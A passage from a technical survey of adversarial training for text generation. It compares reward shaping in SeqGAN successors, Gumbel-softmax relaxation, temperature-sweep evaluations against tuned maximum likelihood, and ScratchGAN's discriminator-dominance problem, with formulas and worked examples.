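Too little maximum likelihood training caused a different failure. When this training stopped after only 20 epochs, far short of convergence, the adversarial phase was slow and unstable. The generator's output was still close to random, so the discriminator gave nearly all of it a very low probability of being real, and almost every word received the same low reward.

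These failures have opposite causes, since a discriminator that lags behind the generator gives misleading rewards and one that is far ahead gives little guidance. Yu and colleagues cite the theorem that assumes the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, but the pretraining experiment suggests that an excellent discriminator is useful only if some of the generator's texts can still score higher than others.

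### Keeping the policy gradient and changing the reward

Suppose the discriminator gives four sampled texts scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.001. The third text's score is four times the first's, but SeqGAN's update is close to zero because the rewards are so small. Several methods addressed this by rescaling the scores.

Che and colleagues found that, even with careful pretraining, their generator had trouble getting positive and stable rewards. Their method, MaliGAN, converts each score to $r_i = D(x_i)/(1-D(x_i))$ and divides by the total over the batch:

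$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sum_{j} r_j} - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log g_\theta(x_i)$$

The four texts now get shares of about 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. With a baseline $b$ of 0.25, the weights are −0.125, 0, +0.25 and −0.125, so the best text gains and the worst two lose, however low the original scores were. (Che and colleagues raise $b$ slowly from 0 to 1 and say that the weights sum to zero at 1. In the formula as printed, that happens at $b = 1/m$. The two agree if each share is first multiplied by the batch size $m$.)

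On its own, the ratio $D/(1-D)$ would give a noisy version of the maximum likelihood gradient, because scores near 1 produce very large ratios, such as 999 for a text with $D = 0.999$. Che and colleagues argue that the generator almost never samples such texts, and that dividing each ratio by the batch total amounts to leaving them out of the calculation.

This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the batch grows. They also prove that, in the limit of a large batch, the update still moves the generator toward the reference distribution when the discriminator is reasonably good but not perfect. However, the update leaves out texts that people write and the generator doesn't, which are the ones the generator most needs to learn. Ordinary maximum likelihood training trains the model on these texts directly.

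One unusually good text can also receive nearly all the weight in a batch, leaving almost none for the others. The full version of MaliGAN therefore keeps the first $N$ words of a reference text, samples several completions, and compares them only with one another. As in MIXER, the generator learns the kept words by maximum likelihood, and $N$ falls during training.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, MaliGAN lowered test perplexity from 138.2 to 123.8. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds unseen text. The improvement is surprising because maximum likelihood training optimises the same quantity on the training set. Che and colleagues attribute it to MaliGAN's resistance to overfitting, so a better regularised baseline might have done as well. Lu and colleagues tracked the likelihood of test sentences for several text GANs, including MaliGAN, and found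 that it was best at the end of pretraining, before any adversarial updates, for all but LeakGAN.

RankGAN replaces the classifier with a ranker. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, compute a feature vector $y$ for each text and measure its cosine similarity to that of a human-written reference $u$. A generated text $s$ then competes with a set $C$ of human-written ones:

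$$R(s \mid u, C) = \frac{\exp(\gamma \cos(y_s, y_u))}{\sum_{s' \in C \cup \{s\}} \exp(\gamma \cos(y_{s'}, y_u))}$$

The reward is the average over several references. If the generated text has a similarity of 0.2 and its only competitor has 0.8, the reward is 0.35 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.0025 with $\gamma = 10$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with $\gamma = 1$ and one competitor the reward can't fall below about 0.12. This lower limit keeps the reward from vanishing but also limits how strongly the ranker can penalize a terrible text.

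RankGAN scored 8.247 on the oracle test. On Chinese poems its BLEU-2 was 0.812, above the 0.746 that Yu and colleagues had measured for real poems. Human judges still rated human-written poems highest, at 6.69, compared with 4.52 for RankGAN's and 3.58 for SeqGAN's, so a higher BLEU score at this level is no longer evidence of a better poem.

*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017) introduced LeakGAN, which discards the discriminator's scores altogether and keeps only their order. In a batch of $B$ texts, the reward is

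$$R_i = \sigma\!\left(\delta\left(0.5 - \frac{\text{rank}(i)}{B}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ sets how steeply the reward falls with rank. With four texts and $\delta = 4$, the rewards are always 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12. The gradient can't vanish, and the calculation costs almost nothing. But the best of four bad texts earns as much as the best of four excellent ones.

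LeakGAN's main novelty is that the discriminator passes its internal features to the generator. At each word, one part of the generator, the Manager, turns the features for the unfinished text into a goal, and another part, the Worker, uses that goal to choose the next word. The generator therefore gets guidance throughout the text as well as a reward at the end.

LeakGAN did very well on long sentences, with a BLEU-4 of 0.437 in Lu and colleagues' comparison on news text, against 0.249 for maximum likelihood. They noticed that SeqGAN drifts toward short sentences, which are easier to get right, and found that LeakGAN was more robust on long ones but collapsed in other ways. LeakGAN's training alternates between adversarial and maximum likelihood phases, so its success doesn't show what the discriminator contributes by itself.

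MaskGAN, which Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai published in 2018, learns to fill in missing words from the words around them. Caccia and colleagues credit it with two ideas that they adopted in their own text GAN: a score for each word and a learned baseline. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, its update has the usual form of an actor-critic method:

$$\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{s \ge t} r_s - V(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)\nabla_\theta \log g_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

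Here $r_s$ is the score of the $s$-th word, and $V$ is the critic, a network separate from the discriminator that predicts the total still to come. The critic learns the baseline, which is the value of the preceding words and which the worked example got from rollouts. A bad prediction adds noise but no bias, because the baseline doesn't depend on the word the generator chooses next. In Lu and colleagues' tests, MaskGAN repeated itself the least of all the models, but its BLEU-4 on news was only 0.094.

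### Making the words continuous

The other approach is to make sampling differentiable. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) does this by replacing the discrete sample with a continuous approximation.

The first step only rewrites the sampling. For each word $i$ in the vocabulary, draw a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1, add the noise $z_i = -\log(-\log U_i)$ to the word's logit $o_i$, and choose the word with the largest sum. This selects every word with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling, but the randomness now comes from outside the network. The second step replaces the choice of the largest sum with a softmax:

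$$\hat y_i = \frac{\exp(\beta(o_i + z_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta(o_j + z_j))}$$

A larger inverse temperature $\beta$ brings the relaxed output closer to a single word. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. The second word has the largest sum of log-probability and noise, so ordinary sampling would output the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0). The relaxed output is (0.35, 0.39, 0.27) with $\beta = 0.2$, (0.33, 0.59, 0.09) with $\beta = 1$, and (0.05, 0.95, 0.00) with $\beta = 5$.

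The discriminator receives a blend of the three word vectors in these proportions, and its derivatives flow back to the logits. These derivatives provide far more information than a REINFORCE reward because they estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, whether increasing its proportion would help. A REINFORCE reward is a single number for the word that the generator sampled.

But these are derivatives for a blend of words, and the finished generator never outputs a blend. A large $\beta$ reduces this bias by bringing the blend close to a real word, but Nie and colleagues point out that the variance of the derivative grows with $\beta^2$. They therefore start $\beta$ at 1 and increase it exponentially. When the final value is 1,000, $\beta$ is about 32 halfway through training.

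Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, made an early attempt to train a text GAN this way. They trained it on 5,000 arithmetic expressions of at most 12 characters, such as "x+x-x/x". The generator sometimes alternated between x and the operators, and a few samples came very close to the training data, but many others broke the grammar, for example by putting two operators in a row. They presented the work as a proof of concept, and *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) judged that their GAN only matched a pretrained LSTM.

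### An easy cue for the discriminator

Relaxation lets the discriminator tell real text from generated text without learning anything about language, because real text reaches it as one-hot vectors and generated text reaches it as blends. The sum of a vector's squared entries is enough to distinguish them. This sum is exactly 1 for a one-hot vector. For the relaxed vector in the example above, it is 0.46 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.91 with $\beta = 5$, and it stays below 1 at any finite $\beta$.

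In principle, the discriminator can separate the two sources perfectly even if the generator's sentences are flawless. The density ratio is infinite for every real text and zero for every generated one. The discriminator's gradient also pushes the generator to remove the cue, which it can do by making its logits more extreme. This makes it more certain of whichever word it already prefers and its output less varied. Nie and colleagues describe this effect at small $\beta$, where the generator mainly learns to produce a sharp distribution and explores less, and suggest that it may contribute to mode collapse.

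One remedy is to blur the real text too. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato gave the correct character a probability of about 0.9, spread the remainder over the others, and then applied the same noise and softmax as for generated text. Their stated reason was that noisy inputs stabilise GAN training, but the blurring also keeps the discriminator from receiving pure one-hot vectors. RelGAN leaves real text one-hot and relies on a large $\beta$ to make the difference between real and generated text tiny.

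Straight-through estimation removes the cue completely. It computes both the one-hot sample $y$ and the relaxed version $\hat y$, and gives the discriminator

$$y + \hat y - \text{stop}(\hat y)$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat its argument as a constant when it computes derivatives. The two copies of $\hat y$ cancel, so the discriminator reads a real word, but the derivatives are those of $\hat y$. The drawback is a mismatch: the discriminator reports how its score would change around the one-hot vector, and the update applies this to a blend somewhere else. The resulting bias generally remains even when $\beta$ is large.

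The REBAR and RELAX estimators also use a relaxed sample, but without adding bias. They use it only to predict the noise in the policy gradient, then subtract the prediction and add back its average. *ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018) applied these estimators to SeqGAN-style training and reported better stability.

### RelGAN's results

RelGAN was the first text GAN to produce realistic text with Gumbel-softmax, according to Nie and colleagues. Its generator uses self-attention over several stored memories instead of relying on one running summary, and its discriminator represents each sentence with 64 separate sets of word vectors. RelGAN still needs maximum likelihood pretraining.

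The table shows results that Nie and colleagues report. They took the other models' oracle scores from earlier papers. Ten people rated each of 100 news sentences per model.

| Model | Oracle test, length 20 | Oracle test, length 40 | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9.04 | 10.41 | 2.75 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 | 10.31 | 2.59 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 | 9.96 | 2.45 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 | 7.19 | 3.01 |
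| RelGAN | 6.68 | 6.77 | 3.41 |
| Real data | 5.75 | 4.07 | 4.45 |

SeqGAN and RankGAN beat maximum likelihood on the oracle test, but the raters preferred the maximum likelihood sentences. RelGAN did best on both measures. However, the comparison favours RelGAN because the maximum likelihood model is an ordinary LSTM, and Nie and colleagues found that replacing RelGAN's generator with an LSTM lowers its scores. A fairer baseline would have been RelGAN's generator trained by maximum likelihood alone.

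They also replaced Gumbel-softmax with plain REINFORCE and left everything else unchanged. The generator then stopped improving after pretraining because the gradient was too noisy to be useful. This is good evidence against REINFORCE without variance reduction, but we can infer little from it about REINFORCE with rollouts, a critic or a well-chosen baseline, none of which they tried.

A higher final value of $\beta$ gave more variety but lower quality. On news text, a final value of 100 gave a BLEU-4 of 0.501, while 1,000 gave 0.435 but covered the reference texts better. In a small sample of image captions from the model trained with 100, the words "man" and "kitchen" kept coming up.

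### Why recent language models use the policy gradient

The methods make different trade-offs to get a usable gradient. In this table, "bias" is relative to the gradient for the current discriminator, except for MaliGAN, where it is relative to the maximum likelihood gradient, the method's target.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | None | High | One score per text |
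| SeqGAN's rollouts | None | Lower | Grows with the square of the length |
| MaliGAN | Shrinks as the batch grows | Lower, unless one text dominates | One score per text, or rollouts |
| RankGAN | None for its own ranking reward | Some noise from the choice of competitors | Rollouts and extra reference texts |
| LeakGAN | Reward depends on the rest of the batch | Limited by the fixed range of rewards | Rollouts and features at every word |
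| MaskGAN | None from the baseline | Lower if the critic predicts well | One extra network |
| Gumbel-softmax | Shrinks as $\beta$ grows | Grows with $\beta^2$ | Derivatives through the discriminator and the whole text |
| Straight-through | Generally remains | Also rises with $\beta$ | Same as Gumbel-softmax |

Language-model systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly use the policy gradient, commonly in the form of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The full version of MaliGAN did much the same in 2017, sampling several completions of the same opening and comparing them only with one another.

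The policy gradient suits large models because the discriminator can be a separate language model that has its own vocabulary and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. With Gumbel-softmax, the discriminator would have to process blends of words, which were not in its training data, and training would require derivatives through every token of a long answer.

Rollouts are impractical for a 1,000-token answer. Four rollouts per position would require sampling about two million extra tokens, whereas GRPO samples 8,000 in total for eight answers of that length. GRPO also needs no critic, which for a large language model would usually be another large network.

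Better generators have also made the simple method workable. SeqGAN failed when its generator was pretrained for 20 epochs, because nearly everything the generator wrote was equally bad. In a group of answers from a modern pretrained model, at least a few are usually better than the rest, so training can reinforce those.

GRPO lacks the per-word detail that rollouts provided. With one reward per answer, it would penalise all three words of "they sleeps soundly" equally, and it would need other samples that begin with "they" to offset the penalty on that word.

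## The temperature test: tuned maximum likelihood against text GANs

The case for SeqGAN and its successors rested mainly on two scores, BLEU and the oracle test. Both are computed only from the texts a generator writes, so they don't measure what it leaves out. In 2018 and 2019, several groups also measured diversity, and much of the claimed advantage seemed to come from a loss of variety. A user can trade variety for higher scores in the same way with a maximum likelihood model, just by lowering the sampling temperature.

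### How repetition earns a high score

*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator which repeats one sentence from the reference corpus gets a perfect BLEU score, and that a grammatical sentence loses points if its word sequences don't appear in that corpus.

The oracle score ignores diversity too, and splitting it into two parts shows why:

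$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[\log p(x)] = H(g) + \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, $H(g)$, is the entropy of the generator's distribution, which measures how varied its output is. The second is the reverse KL, which is zero when the generator matches the oracle. A generator can therefore lower (improve) its score either by getting closer to the oracle or just by producing less varied text.

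Suppose the oracle generates three sentences with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfect copy of the oracle scores 0.90. A generator that always produces the first sentence gets a better score, −log 0.6 = 0.51.

### Adding a measure of diversity

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a software platform for comparing text generators, introduced a diversity score called Self-BLEU. It treats each of $m$ generated sentences as a candidate and all the others as its references:

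$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i, \{x_j : j \ne i\}\big)$$

A high Self-BLEU means that the generated sentences resemble one another. On COCO image captions, LeakGAN's output was closer to the human captions than that of a model trained by maximum likelihood (BLEU-4 of 0.355 against 0.305), but its captions were also much more similar to one another (Self-BLEU-4 of 0.848 against 0.583).

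Self-BLEU has problems too. Random strings of words get an excellent score because they have little in common. The score also depends on the number of sentences compared, since a larger set is more likely to contain a match. *Texygen* doesn't make that number clear, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

The reverse language-model score measures the perplexity of human text under a new language model trained on the generated text. If the generator never writes about sport, the new model will assign low probability to human sentences about sport. Bad grammar in the generated text also worsens the result, so the score reflects both quality and diversity. Its drawbacks are that it requires training another model and that this model adds its own errors.

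*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) tested these scores on human sentences from a restricted set of topics, which simulates a generator that no longer produces the other topics. The reverse language-model score detected the missing topics, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not.

### The temperature sweep

With two scores, there is often no winner, because one model writes better sentences and the other more varied ones. Caccia and colleagues dealt with this by comparing whole curves instead of single points. They used the temperature $\alpha$, a number that divides the model's logits before sampling, which is equivalent to

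$$g_\alpha(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \propto g(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})^{1/\alpha}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability from less likely words to more likely ones. The table shows the effect on a perfect copy of the three-sentence oracle, treating each sentence as a single choice. The last column gives the loss on held-out text, $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log g(x)]$, which is the oracle score with the two distributions swapped.

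| Temperature | Sentence probabilities | Oracle score | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Near 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 | Grows without limit |

A temperature sweep samples from each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is the better model whatever balance of the two the user prefers.

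On SeqGAN's oracle test, even a single change of temperature was enough to overturn the published ranking:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.4, maximum likelihood scores better than every GAN in the table and better than RelGAN's later 6.68. At 0.001, in the last row, the model almost always writes the same sequence, yet it gets the best score of all. Nie and colleagues measured a score of 5.75 for the oracle's own sequences, so both low-temperature models score better than the source they were supposed to imitate. A low score therefore doesn't show that a generator has learned the oracle's language. SeqGAN's improvement on maximum likelihood may have come from better learning,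 reduced variety or both, and the test can't show which.

Caccia and colleagues then tried to make adversarial training perform as well as possible. They found that most official implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse, so they built their own model, RL-GAN, based on SeqGAN. It had six optional features from earlier work: maximum likelihood pretraining, LeakGAN's sharing of discriminator features, a reward for each word, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus, and alternation with maximum likelihood updates. For each dataset, they ran 300 trials over combinations of these features and other settings. For the maximum likelihood model, they used the same code with adversarial training switched off and ran one-sixth as many trials.

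Maximum likelihood still outperformed the GANs at every level of diversity tested, on both the oracle data and a set of news sentences. The best RL-GANs used the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they stayed relatively close to their maximum likelihood starting point. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial updates began.

The news results included these scores, with the GAN figures taken from Lu and colleagues:

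| Source of text | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Human training text | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SeqGAN | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| LeakGAN | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

At a temperature of 0.8, maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN on both scores, although LeakGAN's BLEU-4 had looked impressive next to the 0.249 that Lu and colleagues reported for maximum likelihood. The full maximum likelihood curve also beats SeqGAN, though this row alone doesn't settle that comparison because SeqGAN is more varied than maximum likelihood at 0.8. RL-GAN had its own temperature sweep, but the plot shows the older GANs only as single points, so we can't tell how they would do at other temperatures.

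Two methods without reinforcement learning, cooperative training (CoT) and FM-GAN, did no better overall. CoT matched maximum likelihood on the oracle data but did worse on news. FM-GAN also did worse on news, even after its output was tuned in two ways.

### What the sweep can and can't measure

The temperature sweep has the same faults as the scores it uses. Caccia and colleagues matched the BLEU of human text by lowering their model's temperature only slightly, to about 0.95, but the resulting sentences were often incoherent. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until the model's BLEU-5 was twice that of human text. A higher BLEU than LeakGAN's is therefore limited evidence of better writing. The language-model scores support the result by giving the same ranking, but they are also automatic.

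Another problem is that the method applies the temperature to one word at a time. Suppose a model starts 60% of its texts with A and 40% with B. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B only one. The text that begins with B has probability 0.4, and each of the others has 0.06. A temperature of 0.5 raises B's share to 82% if it is applied to whole texts, but lowers it to 31% if it is applied word by word, because the first word's probabilities are then adjusted without accounting for the endings that follow.

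Word-by-word cooling therefore removes too much variety from the beginnings of sentences. Caccia and colleagues also tried stochastic beam search and rejecting the model's less probable texts. Both gave somewhat better trade-offs between quality and variety, but beam search changes the balance in large jumps, and rejection becomes exponentially slower as the threshold rises. Maximum likelihood also beat RL-GAN when these methods replaced temperature, so the bias that temperature introduces probably doesn't explain the result.

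Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, and higher temperatures led to less diverse text. The LeakGAN paper had suggested raising the training temperature to increase diversity. The generator can compensate for a higher training temperature by learning more extreme logits, which then make its text too repetitive at a normal temperature.

### Independent checks

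Semeniuta and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion a few months earlier, without a temperature sweep. They trained simplified versions of several GANs on 600,000 short sentences, tried up to 100 settings for each, and retrained each model seven times with its best settings. Human raters scored grammar and clarity from 1 to 5, and gave real sentences an average of 4.27.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Human rating | Reverse language-model score (lower is better) |
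|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.204 | 3.37 | 80.3 |
| SeqGAN, plain REINFORCE | 0.225 | 3.49 | 94.6 |
| SeqGAN with rollouts | 0.213 | 2.78 | 106.6 |
| GAN with continuous outputs | 0.197 | 1.40 | 2,273 |

The GAN in the bottom row wrote sentences like "a young woman is sitting on a into into", yet its BLEU was within 0.01 of maximum likelihood's. SeqGAN with plain REINFORCE got slightly higher human ratings, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Its worse reverse score suggests that it covered less of the language. A slightly cooled maximum likelihood model would probably show the same pattern, so this comparison doesn't prove that the discriminator improved anything. When tuned for a combined measure of quality and diversity, the GAN did best at the lowest learning rate available, which is close to no adversarial training.

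*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) tested how well GANs predict real text. It gave generators the beginning of a held-out Wikipedia passage and measured the probability they assigned to the actual next character. For GANs that output characters without probabilities, the paper estimated this probability from 2,000 samples at each position. SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, so its typical probability for the correct character fell from about 28% to 25%. The best conventional models scored 1.19 bits, or about 44%.

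This test favours maximum likelihood, which trains on the same quantity that the test measures. The test also always supplies real prefixes, so exposure bias can't affect the result, and cooling a model too far would worsen its score. But the comparison within SeqGAN is informative, because adversarial training started from a model that scored 1.85 bits and made its predictions worse. Tevet and colleagues thought the text in a few samples had also become slightly worse.

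Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, combined both qualities in single scores. One of these, MS-Jaccard, compares how often each short word sequence $s$ occurs per sentence in real and generated text:

$$\frac{\sum_s \min(c_{\text{real}}(s),\, c_{\text{gen}}(s))}{\sum_s \max(c_{\text{real}}(s),\, c_{\text{gen}}(s))}$$

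The final score is the geometric mean of this ratio over several sequence lengths. Overusing a common phrase or leaving one out lowers the score. On COCO captions, RankGAN had a higher BLEU-4 than maximum likelihood (0.569 against 0.507) but a much lower MS-Jaccard-4 (0.224 against 0.322). On the oracle data, SeqGAN did better than maximum likelihood on the original score but worse on a symmetric distance between the two distributions (10.1 against 7.1).

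In tests by Montahaei and colleagues, maximum likelihood had the best joint scores on captions, news, film reviews and oracle data, and their temperature sweep gave largely the same result. They may have put the GANs at a disadvantage on the real text by stopping GAN training at the best BLEU-4, which rewards repetition, but maximum likelihood training at the best held-out likelihood. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a smaller gap between ScratchGAN and maximum likelihood, and which one did better depended on the score.

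### Why likelihood might be enough

These experiments leave open whether better adversarial training would outperform tuned maximum likelihood. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that even successful adversarial training would mostly be an indirect way of raising likelihood.

Let $f$ be a function that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, with high values for texts that look generated. Its advantage is how much higher it scores generated texts on average:

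$$a = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]$$

If the advantage is positive, one can use $f$ to improve the generator directly by making suspicious texts less likely:

$$g'(x) = \frac{g(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof shows that the average log-loss on the reference texts falls by at least $a^2/2$. In the earlier two-sentence language, people write A and B equally often, and the generator writes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If $f$ is 1 for A and 0 for B, its advantage is 0.4, and the correction changes the generator to about (0.86, 0.14). The log-loss falls by 0.15, from 1.20 to 1.05, which is more than the guaranteed 0.08. Repeating the step, with the advantage recomputed each time, leads to (0.5, 0.5), which maximum likelihood finds by counting.

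Conversely, if another model gives the reference texts a higher likelihood, and the two models' probabilities never differ by more than a fixed factor, the log-ratio of those probabilities can serve as a discriminator with a positive advantage. Under this bound, higher likelihood is therefore associated with lower distinguishability.

The main assumption is that the generator and the discriminator have similar power, so the generator can learn whatever the discriminator has learned. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Suppose we model human ages as uniform between 0 and some maximum. Maximum likelihood must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower value would give the data a likelihood of zero. But then about 17% of the simulated people are 100 or older, which is easy to spot, and a lower maximum would look more realistic.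 The generator that chose its subject and verb independently had a similar limitation.

Language models are far more flexible, but a discriminator can still be stronger than the generator it trains. In that case, the proof combines the two into a larger network. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest training a larger model from the start, which doesn't help someone who needs the small model.

$Z$ is also hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. The paper avoids this sum by having the discriminator judge only the next word after a reference prefix. This is efficient, but the generator never continues its own text, so the efficient version doesn't address exposure bias.

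Finally, the argument depends on a likelihood that is easy to compute. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer alone is hard to compute because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer.

### Pretrained models and tasks with a prompt

The original comparisons used small recurrent networks that wrote without a prompt. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) used pretrained transformers, mainly a 60-million-parameter version of T5, and found that temperature also matters inside adversarial training. A discriminator trained on summaries sampled at temperature 1 gave human summaries an average 0.79 probability of being human, and new samples at temperature 1 only 0.23. But it gave 0.76 to summaries made by always choosing the most probable word. The discriminator was therefore unreliable on the generator's most typical output,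 which is often what users get.

Scialom and colleagues' remedy is to train both networks on samples drawn at a low temperature. They weight each text's reward by $g(x)/g_\alpha(x)$, which keeps the policy gradient correct on average. For example, a text with probability 0.002 under the generator and 0.01 under the cooled version has its reward multiplied by one-fifth. They report the first language GANs to compare favourably with maximum likelihood, on unprompted text (measured with temperature curves), question generation and summarisation. If their result holds up, the earlier failures were at least partly due to how researchers trained GANs.

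*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of training T5 and PaLM2 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters: maximum likelihood, generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon's method), and IQLearn, which needs no discriminator. The paper's version of IQLearn adds to the maximum likelihood loss a penalty that ties each word's probability to an estimate of what can follow it. If the penalty is set to zero, the loss is ordinary maximum likelihood.

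They report that the imitation methods performed at least as well as maximum likelihood on tasks such as summarisation and school mathematics, with more varied output. These results weaken any general claim that next-word training has the best balance of quality and diversity. They are weaker evidence for discriminators, because key gains came from IQLearn trained only on fixed examples. The adversarial version started from a maximum likelihood model and kept maximum likelihood as part of its loss to stay stable.

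No one appears to have published a full temperature sweep on a current large model, with and without a discriminator. *RADAR* (2026), which trains a fake-news detector against a generator, still cites Caccia and colleagues' result and replaces the policy gradient with written feedback. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that text GANs generally did worse than maximum likelihood, but limits this claim to the period before large language models.

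## ScratchGAN: discriminator dominance, vanishing reward and mode collapse

Most of the text GANs in the temperature comparisons began with maximum likelihood training, and the best of them stayed close to that starting point. This makes it hard to tell what a generator can learn from a discriminator alone. DeepMind's *Training language GANs from Scratch* omits the pretraining. ScratchGAN starts from random parameters, and its first outputs are lists of unrelated words such as "because kicking firm transparency accommodation".

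A discriminator learns to recognise such text almost at once, and then gives all of it nearly the same low score. In this state, called discriminator dominance, the scores separate real from generated text but no longer indicate how the generator could improve. The discriminator can be weakened or retrained less often, but the generator can then collapse onto whatever text currently scores highest.

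### Small differences add up over a text

The ideal discriminator's logit, $\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$, is a sum with one term per word. Let $k$ be the average reverse KL divergence per word, measured on the generator's own text. For a text of $T$ words,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\right] = -kT$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a generated text of 10 words has an average logit of −2, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. A text of 50 words has an average logit of −10, which corresponds to a score of 0.00005, even though the generator chooses each word equally well in both cases.

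Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that, for images, separation can even be perfect. An image generator turns a fairly short list of random numbers into an image, so its outputs fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Real images seem to lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, so some discriminator gives 1 to practically every real image and 0 to practically every generated one. Its score is constant around nearly all of these images, so it has no gradient there. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however close together the surfaces are.

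In practice, a discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its scores and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient under the original GAN loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output reacts to its parameters. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect one.

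To see how fast this happens, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator until its samples looked very good, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) reproduces their measurement of the gradient, which shrank by five orders of magnitude "in the best case" after 4,000 updates.

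The theorem doesn't apply directly to sampled text. A language model gives every text some probability, so even the ideal discriminator can't be certain, and REINFORCE doesn't use the slope of the discriminator's score. But near-certainty is enough to cause problems, and Scialom and colleagues cite detection accuracies of around 97% for machine-written articles and summaries.

They also tested whether exposure bias explains this. One discriminator judged texts written entirely by the generator, and another judged human texts in which the generator had supplied only the last word. The first gained more accuracy as the texts got longer, which fits with errors accumulating. The second was still fairly accurate, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation.

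### When every sample scores near zero

Consider a single choice between two equally likely words, A and B, which lead to rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. With a baseline $b$, REINFORCE estimates the gradient for A's logit as $(r_A-b)/2$ if it samples A and $-(r_B-b)/2$ if it samples B. Over many samples, these estimates have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{r_A-r_B}{4}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{|r_A+r_B-2b|}{4}$$

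Averaging over $N$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt N$. The signal therefore matches the noise when $N$ is the square of $(r_A+r_B-2b)/(r_A-r_B)$. ScratchGAN's reward is $2D-1$, which gives these numbers for some invented scores:

| Discriminator's scores for A and B | Baseline | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | None | 4 |
| 0.001 and 0.003 | None | About 250,000 |
| 0.001 and 0.003 | Average reward, with an error of 0.05 | 625 |

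In the second row both rewards are close to −1, and the noise hides the difference between them. A real text has even more noise, because the random choice of each of the other words adds to it. With $D$ itself as the reward, as in SeqGAN, the noise shrinks along with the signal, so a few samples are enough to detect the difference, but the update is 100 times smaller than with scores of 0.2 and 0.4.

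GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which provides a good baseline, and divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the update. These steps seem to solve both problems, but neither can correct errors in the scores. The next table compares a useful discriminator with a dominant one on the same four texts, then shows the effect of changing each of the dominant discriminator's scores by 0.0005, as retraining might do.

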